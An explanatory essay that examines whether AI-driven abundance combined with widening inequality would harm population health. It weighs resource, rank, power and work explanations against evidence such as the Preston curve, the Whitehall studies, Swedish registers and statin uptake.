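# Would AI-driven abundance with widening inequality still damage population health?

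## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Population health means the health of a whole country or region. Researchers usually measure it by life expectancy, death rates or people's ratings of their own health. People in rich countries generally live longer than people in poor ones, and within a country the rich tend to outlive the poor. Epidemiologists and economists have argued for decades about why. Some think that money buys the things that keep people well. Others think that low social status makes people ill regardless of what they can buy, that the very rich affect politics and prices in ways that harm everyone else's health, or that having a job benefits health in ways that income alone does not.

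Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could create conditions in which these explanations predict different health outcomes. If it makes goods, services and medicine far cheaper while income, wealth and status become more concentrated, most people might have more than they do today and still fall further behind those at the top. Whether they would be healthier depends on which explanations are right and how much each one matters.

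### The scenario

After a White House summit on AI in September 2026, the entrepreneur Elon Musk called an "age of abundance" the most likely outcome, with high incomes for everyone and better healthcare, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. Puri (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare* that Musk was less sure everyone would get a fair share. The investor Vinod Khosla had already said that Musk's forecast that money will not matter in 2036 would come true "only if the politics permits this great abundance", as quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*.

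The other half of the ideas comes from economics. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. In the United States it was falling before the AI boom, and Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects AI to speed the fall. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains how far the share might fall. As long as machines need people to run them, adding machines makes each worker more valuable, and wages rise. Once machines can do the whole job, this effect stops and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, every standard model of automation leads to this outcome if automation goes far enough, though some economists dispute the conclusion.

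In this scenario, output and medicine become abundant, labour's share of income falls a long way, and income, wealth and status become more concentrated. People keep control of AI throughout. The scenario leaves open what the people at the bottom can obtain and whether they still have work, and the answer depends heavily on both.

The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of this concentration, runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell puts the US figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Full automation without new taxes could push the income coefficient to something like 0.95. Health researchers work with much smaller differences. *Causal Assessment of Income Inequality on Self‐Rated Health and All‐Cause Mortality* (Shimonovich,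 Campbell and colleagues, 2024) treats a rise of 0.05 as large enough to matter, using the US increase from 0.36 to 0.41 between 1979 and 1990 as its example. A rise from 0.42 to 0.95 would be more than ten times as large. No country has reached that level, so multiplying a known effect by ten would only be a guess.

The Gini coefficient also does not measure how much anyone has. If half of a country's people have incomes of $20,000 a year and half have $80,000, the coefficient is 0.30. If everyone's income were ten times as high, it would still be 0.30.

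### The health gradient and its possible causes

Average health is better at each higher level of income, education or occupation, a pattern researchers call the health gradient. *Health and Inequality* (O'Donnell, Van Doorslaer and Van Ourti, 2013) illustrates it with surveys in which people rated their own health. Among Americans in their fifties, more than 40% of the poorest quarter rated their health as less than good, compared with fewer than 10% of the richest quarter. In the Netherlands, which has universal health insurance and much more equal incomes, the poorest quarter of middle-aged people were still about three and a half times as likely as the richest quarter to rate their health as less than good. Health also improves with income among people who are far from poor.

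Death rates follow the same pattern. Deaton (2003), in *Health, Inequality, and Economic Development*, draws on a study that tracked deaths among about 1.3 million Americans for nine years from around 1980. People with family incomes above $50,000 had a life expectancy about 25% longer than those with family incomes below $5,000. A given sum of money was associated with a much larger drop in the risk of death for a poor family than for a rich one. Much of what follows depends on this pattern of diminishing returns of income to health.

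Researchers often express such differences as a relative risk, which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. If 10 people in 1,000 die in a year in one town and 11 in 1,000 die in the next, the second town's relative risk is 1.1. Shimonovich and colleagues estimate a relative risk of death of 1.02 for each 0.05 rise in the Gini coefficient, or 102 deaths in place of 100. That increase is tiny for any one person but could mean many deaths in a large country, if inequality causes them.

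It is hard to establish that higher income improves health, partly because of reverse causation. People who fall ill often work and earn less, so some sick people are poor because they are sick. O'Donnell and colleagues find that this effect is substantial and works mainly through lost employment. Consistent with this, the health gap between rich and poor in the United States and the Netherlands widens up to middle age and narrows after retirement, when poor health can no longer cost people their wages.

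The other problem is confounding, in which a third factor causes both of the things that are correlated. Education, for example, may both raise earnings and lead people to smoke less. Deaton mentions impatience as another possible confounder, since impatient people may leave school early and also neglect their health. Researchers can avoid both problems by studying a natural experiment, an event such as a lottery win that changes people's circumstances almost at random.

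### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that "inequality is bad for health" may mean any of three things.

They may mean that a person's own income affects that person's health. In that case, an unequal country has worse health because it has more poor people, and a poor person there is no less healthy than someone with the same income in an equal country.

They may mean that a person's rank affects health, so that being near the bottom harms even someone who has plenty. The definition of rank matters a great deal here. O'Donnell and colleagues distinguish a person's distance from the average income, their distance from everyone above them, and their position in the order. If the richest 1% of a country become a thousand times richer, everyone else's distance from the top grows enormously, but nobody's position changes. Similarly, Deaton points out that an ordinary tax that pays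 for equal benefits narrows the distances but normally leaves the order unchanged.

Or they may mean that a society's inequality affects the health of everyone in it, including the rich, through conditions they all share. Two proposed routes are weaker public services and weaker trust between citizens.

Researchers sometimes confuse the last two ideas. Wilkinson (1997) argued in *Socioeconomic determinants of health* that relative living standards affect mortality in developed countries more than absolute ones do. Deaton complains that writers often use the name "relative income hypothesis" for Wilkinson's further proposal that inequality directly harms health. But relative income could affect health without inequality changing a country's average health. Suppose each person's health rises or falls in strict proportion to the distance of their income from the average. Widening the gap then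 lowers the health of the poor by exactly as much in total as it raises the health of the rich, so the average doesn't change.

### An invented curve

Data on whole countries cannot easily tell these claims apart, and an invented example makes the reason clear. Suppose that life expectancy depended only on a person's own income in dollars a year, according to this made-up formula:

life expectancy = 70 + 4 × log2(income / 10,000)

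The logarithm to base 2 counts doublings. If someone with an income of $10,000 lives to 70, and every doubling of income adds four years, then an extra $10,000 adds four years to that person's life and about eight months to the life of someone with an income of $80,000.

Suppose half the people in a country have incomes of $20,000 and live to 74, while the other half have $80,000 and live to 82. Their average lifespan is 78. In a second country with the same average income, everyone has $50,000 and the average lifespan is 79.3. Inequality lowers the first country's average by 1.3 years, even though neither rank nor other people's incomes affect anyone's health in this example. This happens because the rich gain fewer years from having $30,000 more than the poor lose from having $30,000 less.

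In *How much of the relation between population mortality and unequal distribution*, the health economist Hugh Gravelle (1998) used two such countries to show that more unequal countries will have higher death rates even if inequality itself harms no one. The exact shape of the curve doesn't matter as long as it flattens as income rises. Gravelle called the resulting correlation, or part of it, a statistical artefact. Deaton thinks the label is unfortunate because it suggests there is nothing to fix. If higher income improves health, moving money from rich to poor lengthens the average life. Gravelle accepts this. He was criticising the use of national averages to estimate the size of a rank or inequality effect.

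Deaton puts the same point in algebra. Let *h* be a person's health, *y* the person's income measured from the world average, and *v* the variance of incomes in the country, a measure of how spread out they are:

*h* = α + β*y* − γ*y*² − θ*v*

Here β is the benefit of income, γ the rate at which that benefit tails off, and θ the direct harm that inequality does to everyone. Now average over all the people in a country whose mean income, on the same scale, is *m*:

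average health = α + β*m* − γ*m*² − (γ + θ)*v*

The spread of incomes now lowers health by γ + θ. A researcher who finds that unequal countries are less healthy may be seeing θ, γ, or both. In principle, the researcher could estimate γ from the bend in the relation between average income and average health. A multilevel study is safer, because it combines data on individuals with data on the places where they live and so can compare people who have the same income but different surroundings.

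The invented curve keeps adding four years of life for each doubling of income, however high income gets, and this flaw matters for a world of abundance. Deaton also works through a more realistic model, in which income lowers the chance of dying. In that model, the effects of average income and of inequality both shrink to zero as a country grows rich enough. For this to happen, the incomes of the poorest people, not just the average, have to rise past the point where money still makes much difference to health. It is uncertain whether they would in the AI scenario.

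### Two meanings of "damage"

A fall in the labour share might damage health by leaving people less healthy than they are today, or only less healthy than they would be if they shared the same abundance more evenly. The curve shows how different the answers to these two questions can be. In the table below, average income rises from $50,000 to $180,000. Both the curve and the table are hypothetical.

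| Invented case | Income, poorer half | Income, richer half | Life expectancy, poorer half | Life expectancy, richer half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $20,000 | $80,000 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 78.0 |
| Abundance, both halves gain | $40,000 | $320,000 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 |
| Abundance, poorer half loses | $15,000 | $345,000 | 72.3 | 90.4 | 81.4 |
| Abundance, equal shares | $180,000 | $180,000 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |

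When both halves gain, people live six years longer on average than today, but 2.7 years less than they would with equal shares. Sharing may reduce total output, because taxes can discourage work and investment. On this curve, though, output could fall by more than a third and equal shares would still match the unequal case's average of 84 years.

Average life expectancy is also a separate measure from the gap between groups. When both halves of the population gain, the gap widens from eight years to twelve, but nobody is worse off than before. When the poorer half loses, the average still rises by more than three years, even though half the population dies earlier than it does now. National life expectancy could therefore reach a record high even if AI had made most of the poor sicker.

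### Four views of the scenario

Four views of what links economic life to health lead to different forecasts. They are not mutually exclusive, since several mechanisms could work at once.

The resources view holds that health depends on what a person can obtain, such as food, housing, safety and medicine, regardless of what others have. If so, abundance improves health wherever it reaches people, however rich the owners of AI become. Health would be worse than it is today only if lost wages left some people able to obtain less than they can now. It would probably be worse at first than if the gains were shared more fairly, but that gap would shrink as the poorest people became able to obtain more.

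The rank view holds that standing low relative to others damages health in itself, mainly through chronic stress. Deaton points out that if rank is all that matters about income, higher income for everybody improves nobody's health. Abundance could then improve health only through better medicine. But a widening gap would do no harm either, because it leaves everyone's rank unchanged. The forecast that AI-driven inequality will make people sicker therefore depends on a version of the rank view in which the size of the income gap matters.

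According to the power view, concentrated wealth damages health through prices, politics and public services. Khosla's condition is close to this view, and so is Krugman's warning that a falling labour share feeds oligarchy, the dominance of a small and very wealthy class. Cheap medicine helps little if those who control it have no reason to provide it widely. Some things also stay scarce however productive AI becomes. Deaton's example is a town where the richest get the hilltop plots and the poorest live downwind of the smokestacks. The hilltop plots are positional goods, whose value depends on others having less of them, so AI cannot make them abundant. On this view, the middle of society could suffer along with the poor, and average health could fall below today's level despite abundance.

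The work view is that losing work damages health even if the lost income is replaced. It fits none of the three claims about inequality, because the harm would arise even if everyone received the same generous payment. Its forecast depends more on jobs than on money. Krugman expects AI to slow wage growth without causing mass unemployment, and in that case the work view gives little cause for alarm. If AI does most of the work, the harm could reach most working-age adults, including many who are richer than ever.

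## The view that health depends on what people can obtain, not on rank

The resources view draws much of its support from a 1975 graph by the demographer Samuel Preston, which plotted each country's life expectancy against its income per head. Among poor countries, slightly higher incomes went with much longer lives, while among rich countries the curve flattened out. Deaton redrew this "Preston curve" with figures for 2000 and got a similar shape. The link between income and longevity was weak or even absent among the richest countries, but Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006) found that it was still strong elsewhere.

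Preston also compared curves from different dates and found that people lived longer than people in equally rich countries had decades earlier. According to Lutz and Kebede (2018), in *Education and Health*, Preston credited this gain to medical progress. In a follow-up study, Preston accounted for literacy and calorie supply as well as income. Literacy rates ten percentage points higher went with about two more years of life.

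A country can therefore raise its life expectancy by growing richer, which moves it along the curve, or by getting better at preventing and treating disease, which shifts the curve up. Both have mattered over the past 150 years, according to *Health, Income, and the Preston Curve*. AI might do both at once. In a country that is already rich, most of the gain should come from better prevention and treatment, because its average income is on the flat part of the curve. The poorest people there could benefit from higher incomes as well as better medicine, because poorer people still have worse health than richer people within rich countries.

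### Poverty as the explanation

Deaton gives the name "poverty hypothesis" to the simplest version of the resources view, in which unequal countries are less healthy only because more of their people are poor. Other researchers thought they saw something more. In rich countries, they argued, inequality matters for life expectancy more than average income does, so status must take over from poverty as the main social cause of ill health once a country has grown rich. Deaton replies that the poverty hypothesis predicts the same pattern. Take his equation for average health and set θ, the direct harm from inequality, to zero:

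average health = α + β*m* − γ*m*² − γ*v*

One more unit of average income (*m*) adds about β − 2γ*m* to health, which shrinks as the country gets richer. One more unit of variance (*v*) always subtracts γ. Inequality then matters more relative to average income, even though it directly harms nobody, because a rich country can still have poor people whose health depends on money.

British history gives the argument some support. Deaton cites the economist Amartya Sen's figures for life expectancy in England and Wales, which rose by 6.5 years between 1911 and 1921 and by 6.8 years between 1940 and 1951. In the other decades from 1901 to 1960 it rose by 4 years at most, and it tended to rise fastest when the economy grew slowest. Both periods of rapid gains included a world war, when many people found well-paid work for the first time. In the 1940s, food policy also brought fresh milk and vitamins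 to working families. Wilkinson cites the same record, because income gaps seem to have narrowed during the wars. But if the gaps narrowed because the poor were earning and eating better, we can't tell from this record whether people lived longer because of the narrower gaps or because of the better pay and food.

The 1980s are a better test, because inequality in Britain and the United States then grew more through gains at the top than through losses at the bottom. Death rates among people aged 45 and over kept falling unusually fast. Progress slowed among infants and young adults, and Wilkinson blamed inequality for the British slowdown. Deaton argues instead that new techniques for saving underweight babies had already delivered much of their benefit, and that AIDS was killing young adults. He concludes that there is no evidence that making the rich richer endangers the health of the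 poor, as long as the poor keep their own incomes. Murder is a possible exception, because inequality itself does seem to contribute to it.

The same record is hard to reconcile with the view that income is what matters. At most ages, death rates fell slowly from 1950 to the early 1970s, when median incomes were growing fast, and much faster afterwards. Income growth then slowed in the United States but not in Britain, yet death rates followed much the same path in both countries. Deaton credits heart surgery, clot-dissolving drugs and even aspirin for the decline. He went further in his later book, *The Great Escape*. According to Weil (2015), *A Review of Angus Deaton's The Great Escape*, Deaton denies that income growth contributes significantly to better health, because saving lives in poor countries is cheap and many populations have become far healthier without growing richer. On that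 reading, the strongest form of the resources view is about access to medicine and public health more than about money.

A large review published a year after Deaton's article reached a similar verdict on inequality. Lynch, Davey Smith and colleagues (2004), in *Is Income Inequality a Determinant of Population Health?*, went through 98 studies, some comparing whole areas and others multilevel. They found little support for the idea that inequality is a major, general cause of health differences within or between rich countries. Most of the negative or mixed results dated from after 1995, when researchers presumably had better data, according to a later summary in *Is the mediating effect of psychosocial stress on the income–health relationship moderated*. (More recent meta-analyses, such as the one by Shimonovich and colleagues, do find a small association.)

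The best evidence that inequality directly affects health came from comparisons of US states, and Lynch and colleagues thought even that was mixed. Deaton suspects that something else explains the link between a state's inequality and its death rate, because the link largely disappears once researchers account for the share of the population that is Black. Both white and Black Americans die younger where that share is higher, and he doesn't know whether the cause is worse medical care in those places or the strain of American race relations. Lynch and colleagues still favoured reducing inequality by raising the lowest incomes, because that would improve the health of the people who received the money.

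### Cheap medicine and a rising floor

On this view, if AI can diagnose disease for pennies and make new drugs quick and cheap to develop, the Preston curve rises, so people live longer at a given income. If the incomes of the poor also hold steady or grow, nobody loses those gains by becoming poorer. A cheap scan that catches a cleaner's cancer early improves the cleaner's health, however many billions the owner of the scanning software makes.

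In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He was more confident that AI could invent the treatments than that it could reduce inequality.

Medicine may also have less influence on health than such forecasts imply. Weeks and Lavista Ferres (2026), in *How AI can be used to promote public and population health*, attribute only about 20% of a population's health to healthcare and the rest to genes, behaviour and living conditions. They give no source for the figure, and the share depends on what medicine can do at the time. Historians of disease once argued, as Deaton notes, that effective medicine arrived too late to explain most of the long fall in death rates, but they made that argument before the heart treatments of the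 1970s and 1980s. If AI produced cures for the main cancers, the 20% figure would be out of date.

Whether AI care reaches poor patients is less clear. Weeks and Lavista Ferres work at Microsoft's philanthropic AI lab, and several of its projects are meant to help poor people. One maps child undernutrition across Indian villages, another uses satellite data to anticipate surges of malnutrition in Kenya, and a third helps Americans find out whether they qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. These projects show that AI can serve the poor, but not how many people became healthier as a result.

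Some AI systems have done the opposite. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (Nakagomi, October 2026) describes a program that chose patients for extra care by using past medical costs to measure need. Black patients had received less care than equally ill white patients and so had cost less, which led the program to underestimate how ill they were. Other software diagnosed skin conditions much less accurately on dark skin, largely because its training images showed mostly light skin. Developers could correct both faults. But Nakagomi says that much of the evidence on AI and health gaps concerns things like diagnostic accuracy, and that researchers have yet to establish the size of any effect on population health, so the claim that AI care will improve everyone's health is still a forecast.

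### Who gets a new treatment first

The main objection to the forecast comes from fundamental cause theory, which the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan proposed in 1995. *The geography of American longevity* explains that money, knowledge, power and social connections are flexible resources, which people can use against whatever disease threatens them. The rich once used them to escape cholera and now use them to get tested early for cancer. Each new treatment gives people with more resources another chance to move ahead, so the health gradient persists even when the diseases behind it disappear. If AI produced many new treatments, it would give them many more of these chances.

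If this theory is right, the gap between rich and poor should be wide for diseases that people know how to prevent or treat, and narrow for those that nobody can do much about. Lleras-Muney and Glied, in *Health Inequality, Education and Medical Innovation*, found that in the United States the gap in death rates between more and less educated people was wider for diseases with more medical innovation. Randomised trials also support the theory. Schmitz, Lazarevič and Luy (2024), in *No Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality among Catholic Monks*, cite studies in which better-off people gained more from programmes promoting exercise or breastfeeding.

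Defenders of the resources view reply that richer groups' head start with new technology is temporary. The review *Innovative technologies and social inequalities in health* describes research in which poorer groups adopt a technology last, and the gap then shrinks or may even close as they catch up. Defenders can also point out that a wider gap does no harm in itself if the poor live longer too.

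Statins, which lower cholesterol, allow a fairly direct test, because the same drugs seem to have widened a gap in one country and narrowed one in another. Richer Americans were more likely than poorer ones to have high cholesterol before statins, and less likely afterwards. Virginia Chang and Diane Lauderdale found that cholesterol and related blood fats had fallen twice as much among the wealthy as among the poor, according to BioSpace's *Use of Statins Favors the Wealthy, Creating New Social Disparities in Cholesterol*.

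In England, where the tax-funded National Health Service provides care, people in poorer areas took more statins than people in richer ones. *Quantifying the Contribution of Statins to the Decline in Population Mean Cholesterol* (Kypridemos, Bandosz and colleagues, 2015) used national health surveys to estimate what cholesterol levels would have been without the drugs.

| England, 2011–12 | Least deprived fifth of areas | Most deprived fifth of areas |
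|---|---|---|
| Men aged 55 and over taking statins | 36% | 47% |
| Women aged 55 and over taking statins | 20% | 34% |
| Share of the fall in men's cholesterol since 1991–92 due to statins | 34% | 34% |
| Share of the fall in women's cholesterol since 1991–92 due to statins | 16% | 33% |

Statins helped to reduce inequality in cholesterol among women but not among men. Statin use was higher in poor areas, partly because heart disease is more common there and the need is greater, so this doesn't prove that the poor got more than their fair share. The study measured cholesterol, not deaths. Even so, its findings count against the idea that new treatments must favour the rich.

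Universal care can't be the whole reason for the difference. Kypridemos and colleagues cite evidence that disadvantaged people in Sweden, Denmark and Australia, which also have universal systems, took fewer statins than their health warranted. In England, doctors had incentives to use a risk score that counts living in a deprived area as a risk factor for heart disease, which may have helped by giving them a reason to pay closer attention to poor patients. A health service could build the same risk factor into AI software.

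### The gradient under universal care

Sweden has tax-funded healthcare and a large welfare state, but the gap in life expectancy between people with high and low incomes has widened there over six decades. Hagen, Laun and colleagues (2025), in *The rising income gradient in life expectancy in Sweden over six decades*, used records on about 9.4 million people aged 40 and over. In the 1960s, men at the top of the income ranking could expect to live 3.5 years longer than men at the bottom. By the 2010s, the difference was 10.9 years. Among women, it grew from 3.8 years in the 1970s to 8.6. Life expectancy still rose in every income bracket.

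A widening income gap probably did not cause the growing health gap in Sweden, because incomes there became more equal until the early 1990s while the health gap kept growing. This is evidence against the view that health gaps follow income gaps. Hagen and colleagues think it is also a problem for the resources view, and suspect that some third factor is associated with both high income and long life. Reverse causation may also explain part of the pattern. They ranked people by their income two years before measuring deaths, and a long illness could already have reduced someone's earnings by then.

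Hagen and colleagues compared, by cause of death, how many years of life the richest and poorest quarters of the population had gained from fewer deaths before age 75. The two groups gained almost equally from conditions that doctors can treat but people can't easily prevent, while the rich gained far more from conditions that people can prevent. Smoking is the most obvious possible cause. In 1968, Swedish men in the poorest fifth were slightly less likely to smoke than men in the richest fifth, but by 2017 their odds of smoking were more than four times as high. Many deaths, though, are from conditions that are both treatable and preventable, and among men these account for about half of the difference between rich and poor.

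Scotland's results look less favourable to free care. *Socio-economic inequalities in rates of amenable mortality in Scotland* examines deaths between 1991 and 2010 that good healthcare should have prevented. If universal care offset the advantages of class and education, inequality in these deaths should be smaller than inequality in deaths overall, but the study found no significant difference. The Scottish and Swedish results conflict less than they seem to, because the Scottish figures are ratios and the Swedish ones are years gained. When a cause of death becomes rare, a small remaining difference can still be a large ratio. The Swedish ratio for treatable deaths also rose, though more slowly than the others.

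A defender of the resources view could say that the knowledge and peace of mind needed to quit smoking are resources too. That is reasonable up to a point, but the view then includes things that nobody can distribute the way they distribute drugs. On this evidence, cheap AI medicine would help both rich and poor with the conditions it can cure, but it would leave much of the gradient in place unless it also changed how people live.

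Monasteries equalise living conditions as well as medical care. Schmitz and colleagues studied 2,421 German Catholic monks born between 1840 and 1959. Some were *padres*, who had degrees and usually held the leading positions, and others were brothers, who worked as cooks, gardeners or gatekeepers. All had the same housing, similar food and equal access to medical care, and none had money worries. They found no significant difference in survival between the two groups in any generation. Earlier work they cite found that less educated monks outlived less educated men outside, while highly educated monks lived about as long as highly educated men outside. Equal conditions seem to have lengthened the lives of less educated monks without shortening those of highly educated ones.

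Schmitz and colleagues take this as support for fundamental cause theory, since status stopped mattering once it no longer brought extra resources. The finding fits the resources view equally well. But monks also share a close community and a daily routine, and a gardener who has taken a vow of poverty may not mind ranking below a priest the way other people mind ranking below their boss. The study can't show which of these protected the brothers.

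### What would count against the resources view

If health depends on what people can obtain, people who can obtain more should not become sicker. The United States in the 2010s looks like a counterexample. Khanna, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) drew Preston curves for American states and counties in *The U.S. Mortality Crisis as a Preston Curve Reversal*. Between 1980 and 2010, the states grew richer and their people lived longer. From 2010 to 2019, incomes kept rising while life expectancy stalled or fell, and poorer places did worst. U.S. life expectancy reached a record 79 years in 2024, but it had already been 78.7 in 2010, according to PRB's *Progress Stalled*.

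Khanna and colleagues found the same pattern when they allowed for the 2008 recession and for local prices. It appeared among men and women and among Black and white Americans, and was clearest at younger and working ages. They also calculated how long Americans would have lived in 2019 if social and economic conditions had still been related to lifespan as they were in 2010. Changes in income, education, wealth and health insurance predicted longer lives than people actually had, while changes in poverty, income inequality, employment and marriage predicted shorter ones. Social breakdown and inequality may therefore have offset some of the benefit of growth, though the study compares places and can't establish causes.

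This is strong evidence against the idea that a richer country automatically becomes a healthier one. It is weaker evidence against the resources view, because a county's average income can rise while its poorest residents gain nothing, or while rent and medical bills use up what they gain. Khanna and colleagues suggest that income per head may no longer reflect what people can afford. To refute the resources view, researchers would need to find people who became sicker as others gained more, even though they could still obtain at least as much as before, including housing and safety as well as medicine.

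In *How Income Influences Health*, Cui and Chang (2021) conclude that relative income matters for health and absolute income does not, but their study design is too weak to support this. They split a sample of people aged 65 and over in China into four income groups in 2011, 2014 and 2017. In any one year, the richer groups rated their health better than the poorer ones, but within each group, health didn't reliably improve as incomes rose over time. Many things besides income change in six years, and richer people would also be healthier than poorer people in the same year if health depended on what people can obtain.

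Cleaner tests come from lotteries, cash payments, and comparisons of people with the same income in more and less equal places. The resources view would be weakened if extra money did nothing for poor people's health, if people with the same income were much less healthy where others had more, or if rank affected the health of people who lack nothing. Deaton already accepts that a person's position in a hierarchy affects health, perhaps through control over one's own life. He doubts that income has much to do with this, since rank probably protects people most in places such as armies and prisons, where incomes hardly differ.

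## The view that low rank itself makes people ill

Much of the case that low rank makes people ill rests on the Whitehall studies, two long studies of British civil servants. The first examined 18,403 men aged 40 to 64 between 1967 and 1969, according to *Why Do Males in Scotland Die Younger than Those in England?* Brunner (2007), in *Biology and Health Inequality*, reports that over ten years of follow-up, clerks were 2.2 times as likely as senior administrators to die of coronary heart disease. Men in the professional and executive grades, which ranked between the two, were 1.6 times as likely. Deaths from other causes were also more common in the lower grades.

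All these men had stable office jobs and free healthcare, and the country was growing richer. Yet their risk of dying of heart disease rose with each step down in rank, and even professionals died of it more often than the administrators above them. If only poverty made people ill, the risk should have been high among the worst paid and roughly level above them. Smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure together accounted for only about a third of the pattern. Cholesterol did not help explain it, since senior men had slightly higher levels.

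Pay could still explain part of the difference in death rates. Clerks earned less than administrators, and extra money may still improve the health of people who are already comfortable, even if the returns diminish. Civil service grades also differed in education, authority and daily working conditions. The study showed that men in lower grades died earlier, but couldn't show which of these differences was responsible.

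A second study, Whitehall II, recruited 6,895 men and 3,413 women aged 35 to 55 between 1985 and 1988 to look for the cause. People in lower grades again had higher death rates and more heart disease, diabetes and depression, though not more deaths from cancer. *Socioeconomic Status and Subclinical Coronary Disease in the Whitehall II Epidemiological Study* covers 528 of the participants when they were older. Those from lower grades had less control over their work, smaller social networks and more hostility towards others. They also had more financial strain, though there was little in the group as a whole. Supporters of the rank view consider having little say over one's own day a large part of low rank.

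### From a threat to status to heart disease

The proposed mechanism starts with the fear of being judged inferior. In *The Enemy between Us*, the epidemiologists Wilkinson and Pickett rely on Sally Dickerson and Margaret Kemeny's meta-analysis of 208 laboratory studies. Volunteers did stressful tasks while researchers measured their cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. Cortisol rose most, and took longest to return to normal, when other people could judge the volunteers badly and the volunteers could do nothing about it. According to the rank view, people near the bottom of a hierarchy face threats like this for years.

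In an emergency, cortisol and a faster heartbeat help the body cope. If the stress continues, the same response may damage the body. Physiologists call this damage allostatic load, and Brunner suggests that it can push the body towards diabetes. Chronic stress may also keep the immune system mildly active, and this inflammation contributes to disease of the arteries. A study of four European countries, cited in *Is the mediating effect of psychosocial stress on the income–health relationship moderated*, found that countries with more unequal incomes had more inflammation and larger differences in inflammation between social groups. Four countries are too few to rule out other explanations.

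In Whitehall II, the damage seemed to be metabolic syndrome, a combination of abdominal fat, high blood pressure and unhealthy levels of blood sugar and blood fats that raises the risk of heart disease. Among men, it was more than twice as common in the lowest grade as in the highest, and among women, more than four times as common. Smoking, drinking, exercise and general obesity accounted for a third of the difference among men and a tenth among women. Brunner also reports that people with job strain, which usually means high demands and little control, were more likely to develop metabolic syndrome and heart disease later. Because the strain came first, this is better evidence than a single survey would provide, though job strain isn't the same as rank.

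Behaviour is a second path from low rank to illness. People who feel looked down on may smoke, drink or overeat because it makes them feel better for a while. If so, smoking is one of the ways low rank kills, and a researcher who adjusts for smoking removes part of the effect of rank. Brunner is unsure how much of the harm comes directly from stress hormones and how much from behaviour.

Some experiments don't fit the direct path well. If low rank makes people more sensitive to being judged, low-ranking people should produce more cortisol when judged. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm* describes two studies, one of students who rated their own status and one of army recruits who rated each other, in which the high-status people responded more strongly. Supporters of the rank view could reply that a stress system worn out by overuse responds weakly. But the recruits had been at boot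 camp for only a few weeks, and if both strong and weak responses count as support, the theory becomes hard to test.

### Did low grade come first?

Some civil servants may have been in low grades because of poor health or a hard childhood, rather than becoming ill because of their grade. Case and Paxson (2010), in *The Long Reach of Childhood Health and Circumstance*, found that early life predicted the grade at which people joined the civil service and whether they won promotion. It also predicted their health as adults, even among people in the same grade. They then compared each person's health and grade at different times, which removes the influence of anything fixed, such as childhood. They found that health affected people's later grade, but found no evidence that grade affected their later health.

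This is a serious problem for the usual reading of Whitehall, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Case and Paxson measured health by asking people to rate their own. Artery disease can build up for decades before anyone notices it, so a promotion at 45 might do little for how someone feels at 50 and still affect when they die.

Other research suggests that health affects social position most strongly early in life. *Health and health behaviours in adolescence as predictors of education*, a Finnish study, found that teenagers' health and habits predicted their education and occupation as adults, but only modestly. *The reciprocal relationship between material factors and health in the life course* uses surveys of older people in England and the rest of Europe. It found that between childhood and adulthood, health affected people's material circumstances about as much as circumstances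 affected health, but that between adulthood and old age, circumstances had a much larger effect on health than the reverse. This is some evidence against the claim that the gradient is entirely due to selection. But the study measured material circumstances, so it supports the resources view at least as much as the rank view.

The other main objection is that smoking, diet and exercise may explain the gradient. The first Whitehall study seemed to show that they mattered little. In *Health Behaviours, Socioeconomic Status, and Mortality*, Stringhini, Dugravot and colleagues (2011) measured these behaviours repeatedly over the years instead of once, and found that they accounted for most of the gradient in Whitehall II. They then repeated the analysis for GAZEL, a study of workers at the French national gas and electricity company.

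| | Whitehall II (Britain) | GAZEL (France) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 people a year, highest grade | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people a year, middle grade | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people a year, lowest grade | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Extra smokers in the lowest grade at the start, compared with the highest | 19 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Share of the gradient that smoking, drinking, diet and exercise account for | 75% | 19% |

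The British figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to more than 100%, but the contrast with France is large. Unhealthy habits were about equally dangerous in both countries. They differed much less by grade in France, yet the French gradient in deaths was at least as steep.

The French results therefore support part of the rank view and weaken another part. They show that a steep gradient can exist without big differences in behaviour, so something else must contribute to it. Stress is one candidate. Money, access to care and working conditions are others, although the French figure hardly changed when Stringhini and colleagues looked only at white-collar staff. But if low rank drives people to smoke, it should have done so in France too. Stringhini and colleagues think culture may explain the difference, or that France was at an earlier stage of the smoking epidemic,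 before the better-off had begun to quit.

Studies in which someone's rank changes while their resources stay the same would be a better test than either of these.

### From a workplace to a whole society

Whitehall grades are workplace ranks. If AI did most jobs, few people would have a boss, so workplace rank would matter to far fewer people. On the rank view, the harm would continue only if low standing in society at large also makes people ill.

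Wilkinson and Pickett believe that low rank itself makes people ill, and that wider income gaps strengthen the effect. Their explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors lived at different times in hierarchies where the strong took what they wanted and in egalitarian bands that depended on sharing. People can therefore behave in either way, depending on how unequal their society is. In an unequal one, they worry more about status, trust each other less and compete more. "Inequality ups the stakes about social position, status and everything else," Wilkinson told the New Statesman.

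Wilkinson and Pickett's theory goes well beyond the Whitehall studies. If the civil service doubled the pay of its top administrators and changed nothing else, every clerk would have the same income, boss and grade as before. Their theory still gives reason to expect more heart disease among the clerks, because it holds that a wider gap makes being a clerk feel worse, but the Whitehall studies do not.

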